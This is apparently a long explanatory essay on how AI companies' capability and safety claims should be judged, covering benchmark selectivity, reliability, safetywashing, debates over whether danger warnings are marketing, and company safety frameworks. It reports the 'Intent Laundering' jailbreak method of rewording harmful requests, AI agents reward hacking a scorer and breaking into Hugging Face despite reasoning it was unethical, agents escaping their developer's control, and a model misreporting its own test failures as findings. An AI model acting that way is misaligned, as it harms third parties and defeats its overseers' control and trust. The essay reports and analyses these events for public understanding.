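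So AI can prove important theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is hard to explain if language models only repeat their training text. But two successes don't show how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve, or how much the attempts cost.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for AI, in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1%. By November, the foundation had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Both of Astra's scores are genuine, but an advertisement that gave only the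 100% would hide that Astra trailed a competitor on the standard setup.

Companies can also choose which capabilities to advertise. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on that index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each have truthfully claimed to have the best model by one of these measures.

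METR, which doesn't sell a model, measures the length of task that AI can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. This is rapid progress, but a model with a 27-hour horizon by definition fails half of its 27-hour tasks, so the result doesn't justify leaving it unsupervised for that long.

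### Getting it right every time

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, 165 general tasks such as web research and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. One of their measures is consistency. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

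Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1. This makes some sense, because someone whose agent always fails at a task at least learns not to use it for that task.

Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when given a reworded request. Models became better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, but on the general tasks they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

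The study used only two sets of tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy, but it doesn't show how large the gap is now. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer-service test's original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. A correct solution loses marks if the answer key is wrong, so faulty benchmarks can understate what AI can do as well as overstate it.

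Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade a person's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

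*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this large difference.

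Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so its finding of "none on any task" applies only to the remaining tasks and is less damning than it sounds. For example, Epoch removed a simple charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. Even so, the remaining tasks are fairly ordinary office work, and an employer who dismissed staff because of benchmark scores could find that AI can't do all of their work.

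AI can settle a famous mathematical problem and still botch a research plan. A program can check whether a proof is valid, and the model can keep trying, whereas a research plan takes judgment both to write and to assess. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

This may also help explain why the evidence on productivity is so mixed. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a company filing, reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But their usefulness didn't necessarily grow by as much. OpenAI's figures are more informative. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that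 would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI made that estimate itself, and it has an interest in the result.

The effect on the whole economy is much harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and productivity might have grown more slowly without AI. But growth of 2.1% is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has already transformed the average workplace. Kapoor and Narayanan expect productivity gains to come slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before they benefit from a new ability. Hong and colleagues add that people still have to find and fix the mistakes in work that is only 65% right.

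### Safety scores that measure capability

AI companies also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test qualities such as truthfulness and ethical understanding. Some of these scores go up just because a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how common this is.

They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. Models that beat the average on one test tend to beat it on the others, so one number can capture most of the differences between them. The researchers found it with principal component analysis, a method that picks the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, and wⱼ is the weight for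 that test, then

capability score of model i = Bᵢ₁w₁ + Bᵢ₂w₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂w₁₂.

This number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. For comparison, they noted that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

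| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
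| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists known jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, which a capable model can do even if it would not act accordingly.

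The choice of formula can also turn a safety score into a capability score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about five times as high. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first scores better only because it is more accurate. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with good Brier scores, but only a 20.1% correlation with good scores on a measure that isolates calibration.

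Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score for a third of their overall reliability score. That third should improve with accuracy alone, which makes the small improvement in overall reliability even more striking.

A chatbot that stops repeating a medical myth is safer to consult, even if it stopped only because its developer built a bigger model. But the developer can't fairly credit special safety work for the improvement, and the same growth in capability may increase other dangers. In this study, the models with more knowledge of ethics generally also had more knowledge that would be useful to someone making a biological weapon.

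The study covers models available in 2024, and developers have changed their training substantially since then, so its exact correlations may not apply to current models. But the weak link between capability and resisting jailbreaks fits the AI Security Institute's later finding that capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks.

Ren and colleagues give an example of a leading company making this mistake. The BBQ benchmark tests for social bias with ambiguous questions. It also includes unambiguous questions for comparison, which mostly test reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, even though scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. This was misleading, but it could easily have been an honest error.

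### Dangerous requests that sound dangerous

Other safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but those requests may be nothing like what a real attacker would write. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that many requests contain phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", which make the user's bad intent obvious.

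The researchers reworded harmful requests from three test sets to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim, and tried both versions on ten models. An AI judge counted an attack as successful if the answer was both unsafe and practical. On AdvBench, the rewording raised the average success rate from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rate rose about as much on StrongREJECT, the third set, from roughly 4% to 88%, and somewhat less on HarmBench, from roughly 11% to 79%. When the researchers kept revising the requests that failed, the success rate reached 90% to 100% on every model they attacked this way, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

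The most likely explanation is that these models had learned to refuse alarming words more than harmful aims. A company that reported the 3.86% would be reporting its test score accurately, but that score would be a very poor guide to what an attacker could do. Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI, so they may benefit if companies lose faith in the free datasets. An AI judge can also make mistakes, but it would have to be wrong most of the time to explain a jump from 4% to 88%. The models the researchers name are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both resisted FAR.AI's common jailbreaks much better than other models did.

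AdvBench is also repetitive. More than 45% of its 520 requests were nearly identical to another in the set. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. This repetition weakens the 0.6% upper bound on the failure rate that a run with no failures would otherwise support. If the 520 requests amounted to only 100 different ones, the bound would be about 3%.

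### Why a capable model isn't thereby a safe one

The best-supported claims are about what AI can do under tested conditions. AI can prove important new theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so sceptics who still say that language models can't do anything difficult are wrong.

Companies more often inflate their claims when they generalize from a test to ordinary use. A model that gets a perfect score on a special setup may not get one on the standard setup, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do someone's job. A low attack success rate on AdvBench is even weaker evidence that a guardrail would stop a real attacker.

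A true capability claim does not support a safety claim, because it describes what a model does at its best, while safety depends on what the model does at its worst. A model can also understand a rule and still break it. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that the attack was unethical, then carried it out anyway. A benchmark like ETHICS might have scored them well for recognising the problem.

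A more capable model needs better evidence of safety, because its failures can do more damage. Jailbreaking a model that can't write working code won't help a hacker much. OpenAI's claim that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws gives the public a good reason to want a model that attackers can't easily turn against them.

Golchin and Wetter's results are strong evidence against some safety scores, but they don't show that the models are useless, as critics might conclude. Their attacks succeeded only when the models gave answers that were both practical and unsafe.

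## The charge that warnings of danger are advertising

When OpenAI announced that Astra can find unknown security flaws, it both warned the public and impressed customers. Many critics think impressing customers is the real purpose of such warnings. They say AI companies talk about danger, including human extinction, because a dangerous product sounds powerful.

### Criti-hype

The usual word for this is "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech according to Vice, coined it in a 2021 essay. He used it for critics of technology, not the companies that sell it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun (2023) recommended the essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on the hype of the technology's advocates.

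Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word "criti-hype" with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about critics who warn that Meta can control minds. Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, and these critics accept that claim but treat it as bad news. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, complaining that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

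Critics now also use the word when companies exaggerate the danger of their own products. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a more serious accusation, because the critics Vinsel described may have honestly believed an advertisement, whereas Jones accuses the companies of spreading disinformation.

Spelled out in full, the argument against the companies has four steps:

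1. Warnings of danger make an AI product look powerful.
2. Companies gain from this, through investment or through rules that suit them.
3. So the companies don't believe their own warnings.
4. So the danger isn't real.

Few critics defend all four. Jones mocks predictions of extinction, but also says rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, and calls the existential threat "very real".

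### Whether fear attracts money

The first step is plausible, since people would fear a takeover only by a program they thought was capable. The second is harder to establish. In Raconteur, Cade Diehm of the World Ethical Data Foundation writes that with every new scare "another zero is added to someone's valuation", but gives no figures.

In *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, Howell (2026) made nearly the opposite argument that September. He pointed out that companies planning to sell shares don't normally disparage their own product, and he predicted that nobody would invest in an industry that admitted to such enormous liabilities. He was proved wrong two months later, when Anthropic went public at a value of $1.7 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).

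That doesn't make Diehm right. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, which is enough to explain investors' interest. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the company had been aiming for $2 trillion, so the warnings might even have lowered the price. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so anyone can check how they move on days when its executives warn of danger.

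Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. In June the US government forced Fable 5 offline for over two weeks, partly because it feared abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported that about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the share sale. Some people evidently didn't think that fear was good advertising. In August Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that they wanted the company to run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin".

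A second version of the charge, which fits Anthropic better, is that AI companies use warnings to look trustworthy rather than powerful. Gary Marcus told the press in June that talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). He meant that the companies were trying to calm a hostile public. Sharechat's *Anthropic asks investors to trust it won't do evil* likewise describes the company as selling investors a vision of responsible stewardship. The State of AI, a news site, adds that Anthropic risked very little by making such warnings until it had to put them in a signed securities filing. Even there, they are ambiguous evidence of what the company believes. A company can get sued for leaving a risk out of a prospectus, so its lawyers will include dangers its executives consider remote.

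### Regulatory capture

Warnings of danger might also win a company favourable laws. Regulatory capture happens when an industry makes the rules meant to restrain it serve its own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would sideline its competitors. LeCun has argued something similar.

A safety law could favor large developers by imposing fixed costs. If it cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its current annual sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $30 million would spend two thirds. But whether a law has this effect depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, so it does little to help them against small ones. Large developers have also opposed some safety rules, as OpenAI did in 2024 with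 SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill.

Howell's better example is a September essay in which Amodei asked for "waivers of antitrust restrictions" so that AI companies could coordinate their pace. Howell calls this a request to form a cartel. Companies that meet to discuss slowing down could also agree to stop undercutting each other's prices. But someone who sincerely feared a race would need the same waiver, because an agreement between competitors to slow down might otherwise be illegal. Anthropic's response to a narrow waiver that covered only safety and required a regulator at the meetings would reveal more about its motives.

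Sacks also thinks the public's fear of AI is manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The theory draws on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors. Sacks cites polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He blames the donors' money for the gap, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain it.

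Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, replied to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the billionaires' main concerns. He added that some rich people's belief that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The same point applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist, whose interest in light regulation doesn't prove him wrong.

His two accusations are somewhat at odds, though. If warnings have turned Americans against AI, the warnings are bad for sales, and Anthropic could gain overall only if the regulations hurt its competitors more than the bad publicity hurt Anthropic.

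### Why the last two steps fail

Companies could profit from their warnings and still believe them, as dentists do when they warn patients about tooth decay. To show that a company doesn't believe its warnings, a critic would need evidence such as internal messages in which executives mock them, or private decisions that would make no sense if the executives believed them.

Concluding that AI is safe because the warnings are insincere is a worse inference, since an insincere warning can still be true. If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, the warnings aren't evidence either way. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% before hearing them should still put it at 5%. The warnings would be a reason to lower that number only if companies were more likely to warn about a safe technology than about a dangerous one. To show that the danger isn't real,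 a critic needs evidence about AI systems, for example that developers can still control them as they become more capable.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

This dispute drew much more attention after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that his thread had 169 million views by 13 September.

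Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him saying Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

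The news site Zeteo published two essays on whether to believe these warnings. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, replied that the industry isn't the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading, and that the story sounds like a science fiction film. Marx's objection is mostly to the people giving the warnings, so it conflicts with Soares's claim less than it seems to. Soares could be right about AI even if industry executives are unreliable. The story's resemblance to a film isn't evidence either way, since films have also depicted real dangers such as pandemics and asteroid strikes.

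Marx also says that stories of AI agents "escaping" generate press and impress investors. That is a poor explanation of the July break-in. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and California has sued OpenAI over it.

### What the speakers gave up

A warning is less likely to be advertising if the person giving it loses money by doing so. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in AI. But if he had wanted to profit by frightening people, he could have waited until November, received his Anthropic shares, and posted the same thread. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, which weakens his accusation but makes him more credible.

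Hubinger kept his job, but his statement was awkward for his employer. During the same dispute, an Anthropic spokesperson boasted of "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company trying to present itself as responsible wouldn't choose to have its head of alignment science announce that it had no plan.

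Joe Benton, another former Anthropic employee, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Howell objects that Benton had moved to METR, the evaluator whose staff Amodei wants working inside AI companies. This is a fair reason to give Benton's support less weight.

Coxon and Hubinger were probably sincere, but that doesn't show what their bosses believe. The bosses' conduct is harder to interpret. In June, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) noted that both companies had called for a global slowdown, launched new flagship models and filed for share sales within the same fortnight. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

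Stanciuc thinks this is a trap rather than hypocrisy, because each company believes that stopping would hand the lead to someone less careful. An executive might put the chance of extinction at 12% if a careless competitor wins and 10% if his own company does. He could then believe his own warnings and still race as hard as he can, getting rich in the process. The weakness in his reasoning is that his racing may raise both probabilities. The reasoning is also very convenient for him, but that doesn't mean he is insincere.

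OpenAI did give up a chance to raise money when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". That looks like a real sacrifice for a company that needs so much capital. But OpenAI was losing about $10 billion a quarter, so it may have had other reasons not to disclose its finances to investors.

### Before there was anything to sell

Fear of AI is much older than today's AI companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, when there was no AI product to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So he didn't invent the worry to sell ChatGPT, though it may have been useful to him since.

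The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea that warnings of AI danger are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", according to testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. He had worked in the field since before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and said that these concerns go back decades. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to hype their products. His view that the concerns are real but sometimes exaggerated is probably the most sensible one, because people can exaggerate a real fear more convincingly than an invented one.

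People outside the companies can also benefit from warning about the danger. Soares, for example, co-wrote a bestselling book about it. The UK AI Security Institute sells neither models nor books, and its finding that agents are becoming harder to monitor is better evidence than any executive's essay because it comes from tests.

### Earlier alarms

The best-known false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

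The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2, or at least early. Later models can write convincing spam in bulk. But if every failed warning counts as early, no warning can ever be wrong, so OpenAI deserves only partial credit. OpenAI's finances are consistent with either a sincere warning or advertising. It was still a non-profit when it gave the warning, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

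Later events have given more support to a similar warning made seven years afterward. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that one company considered its latest model too powerful to release publicly. Within three months, OpenAI's agents had shown that models of that generation could break into a real company using previously unknown flaws.

Jones says that none of the industry's past alarms, including loss of control, has come to pass. He was writing in late October, three months after OpenAI temporarily lost control of hundreds of agents. Nobody died, but it was the kind of event the warnings described. Jones also lists Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. These optimistic predictions show that technology bosses are bad at forecasting, which is a reason to distrust their numbers whether they are predicting benefits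 or dangers.

Jones has a stronger complaint about round numbers that come without evidence. Hubinger's 10% is very hard to check. If humanity survives the decade, that is also the outcome he considered most likely, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check his estimate. Suppose someone gives Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% each a 50% chance of being the right estimate. Ten years of survival should lower the chance that Hubinger's was right only to about 47%.

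Amodei's essay makes a claim that comes closer to being testable. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Because he wrote "could", the claim won't be proven false if this doesn't happen, but if nothing remotely like it has happened by September 2027, people should trust his next forecast less.

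### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, argued in an essay on its website, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone. Critics usually make that complaint about a company's claim to be safe.

Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its central argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded humans for having descendants, and nobody could have predicted from this that they would love ice cream. Similarly, developers train a model to be helpful but can't predict what it will want once it has power. The book concludes that the model's preferences will be alien, and that it will kill humans as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

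Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, object that this theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, not about existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained well-behaved models to seem nice, so the models' behaviour reveals little about their motives. The three founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, when the cookies are consistent with such a plot but aren't evidence for it.

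They also dispute the analogy between evolution and training. Evolution can act on a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of what the brain learns. Training adjusts every one of a model's parameters directly, so it should control the result much more closely. They think training is more like raising a child, and children raised to believe that lending at interest is wrong generally do believe it.

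Their last argument is that AI won't jump from helpless to all-powerful. They say there will be a long period when AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, and that developers can use this time to find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried a copy of Mechanize's essay, made two good replies. The reader pointed out that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable. A weak model can't carry out a long deception, so the lack of one today is only weak evidence about stronger future models. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.

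This reply works, but it limits how confident anyone can be in the prediction. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried because their theory has passed many other tests. Without such tests, an argument can show that a disaster is possible, but it gives little support to the confidence in the book's title.

Another reader wrote that it doesn't matter whether a model's preferences are alien. The Mechanize founders had answered that the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, are all distinctly human. That isn't very comforting, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also be a disaster.

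The events of 2026 partly support each side. The July break-in grew out of agents trying to fool a scorer. This behavior is called reward hacking, and the essay had named it as one of the more plausible risks. OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring, as the essay would predict. But developers can only fix problems they notice, and OpenAI's leaders missed the early signs of this one. If monitoring keeps getting harder, developers will find it harder to notice and fix problems. The claim that developers will always catch problems in time is no easier to test in advance than the claim that they won't.

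Mechanize sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training agents, and it wants to automate the whole economy. A slowdown would hurt its business, and its founders admit in their first line that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their financial interest is as good a reason to check their arguments as Anthropic's is to check Anthropic's. It also counts against the theory that warnings of doom help sell AI, because if they did, a company that depends on the AI boom would have little reason to argue against them.

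### Overstating both danger and safety

A company can exaggerate both how dangerous AI is and how well it controls the danger, just as a burglar alarm salesman can exaggerate both the number of burglars and the quality of the alarm. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a guardrail cuts that to 0.5%, the guardrail removes half a percentage point of risk. A company that claims the guardrail cut the risk from 10% to 0.01% makes it look about twenty times as valuable.

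O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a similar charge, that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Anthropic's statement in September had both elements, since the spokesperson praised its safeguards and also spoke of "unprecedented risks". These claims are compatible, because the strongest safeguards in the industry could still be far too weak, which is roughly what Hubinger said.

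Critics can also combine the two charges. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale and still thinks OpenAI's July tests were "reckless". He compares them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one of them won't crash. Like a car, a chatbot can do harm without being superintelligent, for example by encouraging a depressed teenager to hurt herself.

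But some criticisms of AI contradict each other. Diehm calls language models "statistical parrots". A critic who means by this that they can't do anything difficult can't consistently warn that a jailbroken one will break into a bank, because jailbreaking a model that weak would hardly matter.

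## Company safety promises and the outside checks on them

A company that warns of danger usually promises to control it, and promises are harder to check than statements about the present. "Our guardrail blocks 99% of attacks" is already true or false when the company says it. But a company can break the promise "We won't release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards" only once it has a dangerous model, and by then it may have weakened the promise. It could keep the weaker version, and people who had relied on the original could still fairly feel cheated.

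Companies can also have honest reasons for rewriting their safety promises. They made the first detailed ones in 2023, about models nobody had built yet, and some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. California's SB 53 allows large developers to change their safety frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How a safety framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In the basic procedure, a company describes a dangerous ability, tests whether a model has it, works out what safeguards a model with that ability needs, and decides whether to go ahead.

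OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it could really help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious damage while still inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

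Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, gives a larger role to Risk Reports. The company publishes its assessment of the dangers in these reports, and outside reviewers examine it.

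In all three frameworks, the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision. It may judge itself honestly, but a pass is weaker evidence than one from an outside evaluator.

### What the companies rewrote

Anthropic made the biggest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and a list of what it plans to do itself. An appendix sets out separate commitments that depend on what competitors do.

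Anthropic's main justification was that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may be right, but the same argument applied when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, because it had competitors then too. Anthropic could answer that it had hoped rivals would copy the pledge or governments would impose it on everyone. Either way, people who trusted Anthropic because it had promised to stop no longer have that reason to trust it.

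The rewrite also strengthened some things. Anthropic (2026) said it was adding measures to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making", and the Risk Reports give outsiders far more to examine than a promise to pause. But outside reviewers can only criticise a bad decision that the old pledge would have prevented if Anthropic had kept it.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version allows the release of a model rated "high" if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The change is smaller than it seems, because the old score already took safeguards into account. Removing persuasion from the list of tracked dangers was a clearer weakening. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.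 Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

The 2025 version also added a clause that applies if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

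OpenAI presumably reasons that a strict guardrail on ChatGPT protects few people if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Critics, including Tegmark, objected that the clause would encourage companies to copy the least careful competitor. The condition about staying more protective doesn't prevent this. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's guardrails for only $58, so a guardrail that cost $100 to break would be more protective and still very weak. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. The public announcement is the most useful of the four, because outsiders could at least see that OpenAI had lowered its standards.

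eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already revising the framework again and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The costly pause fits the rule that Critical models need safeguards during development, but OpenAI ordered it only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

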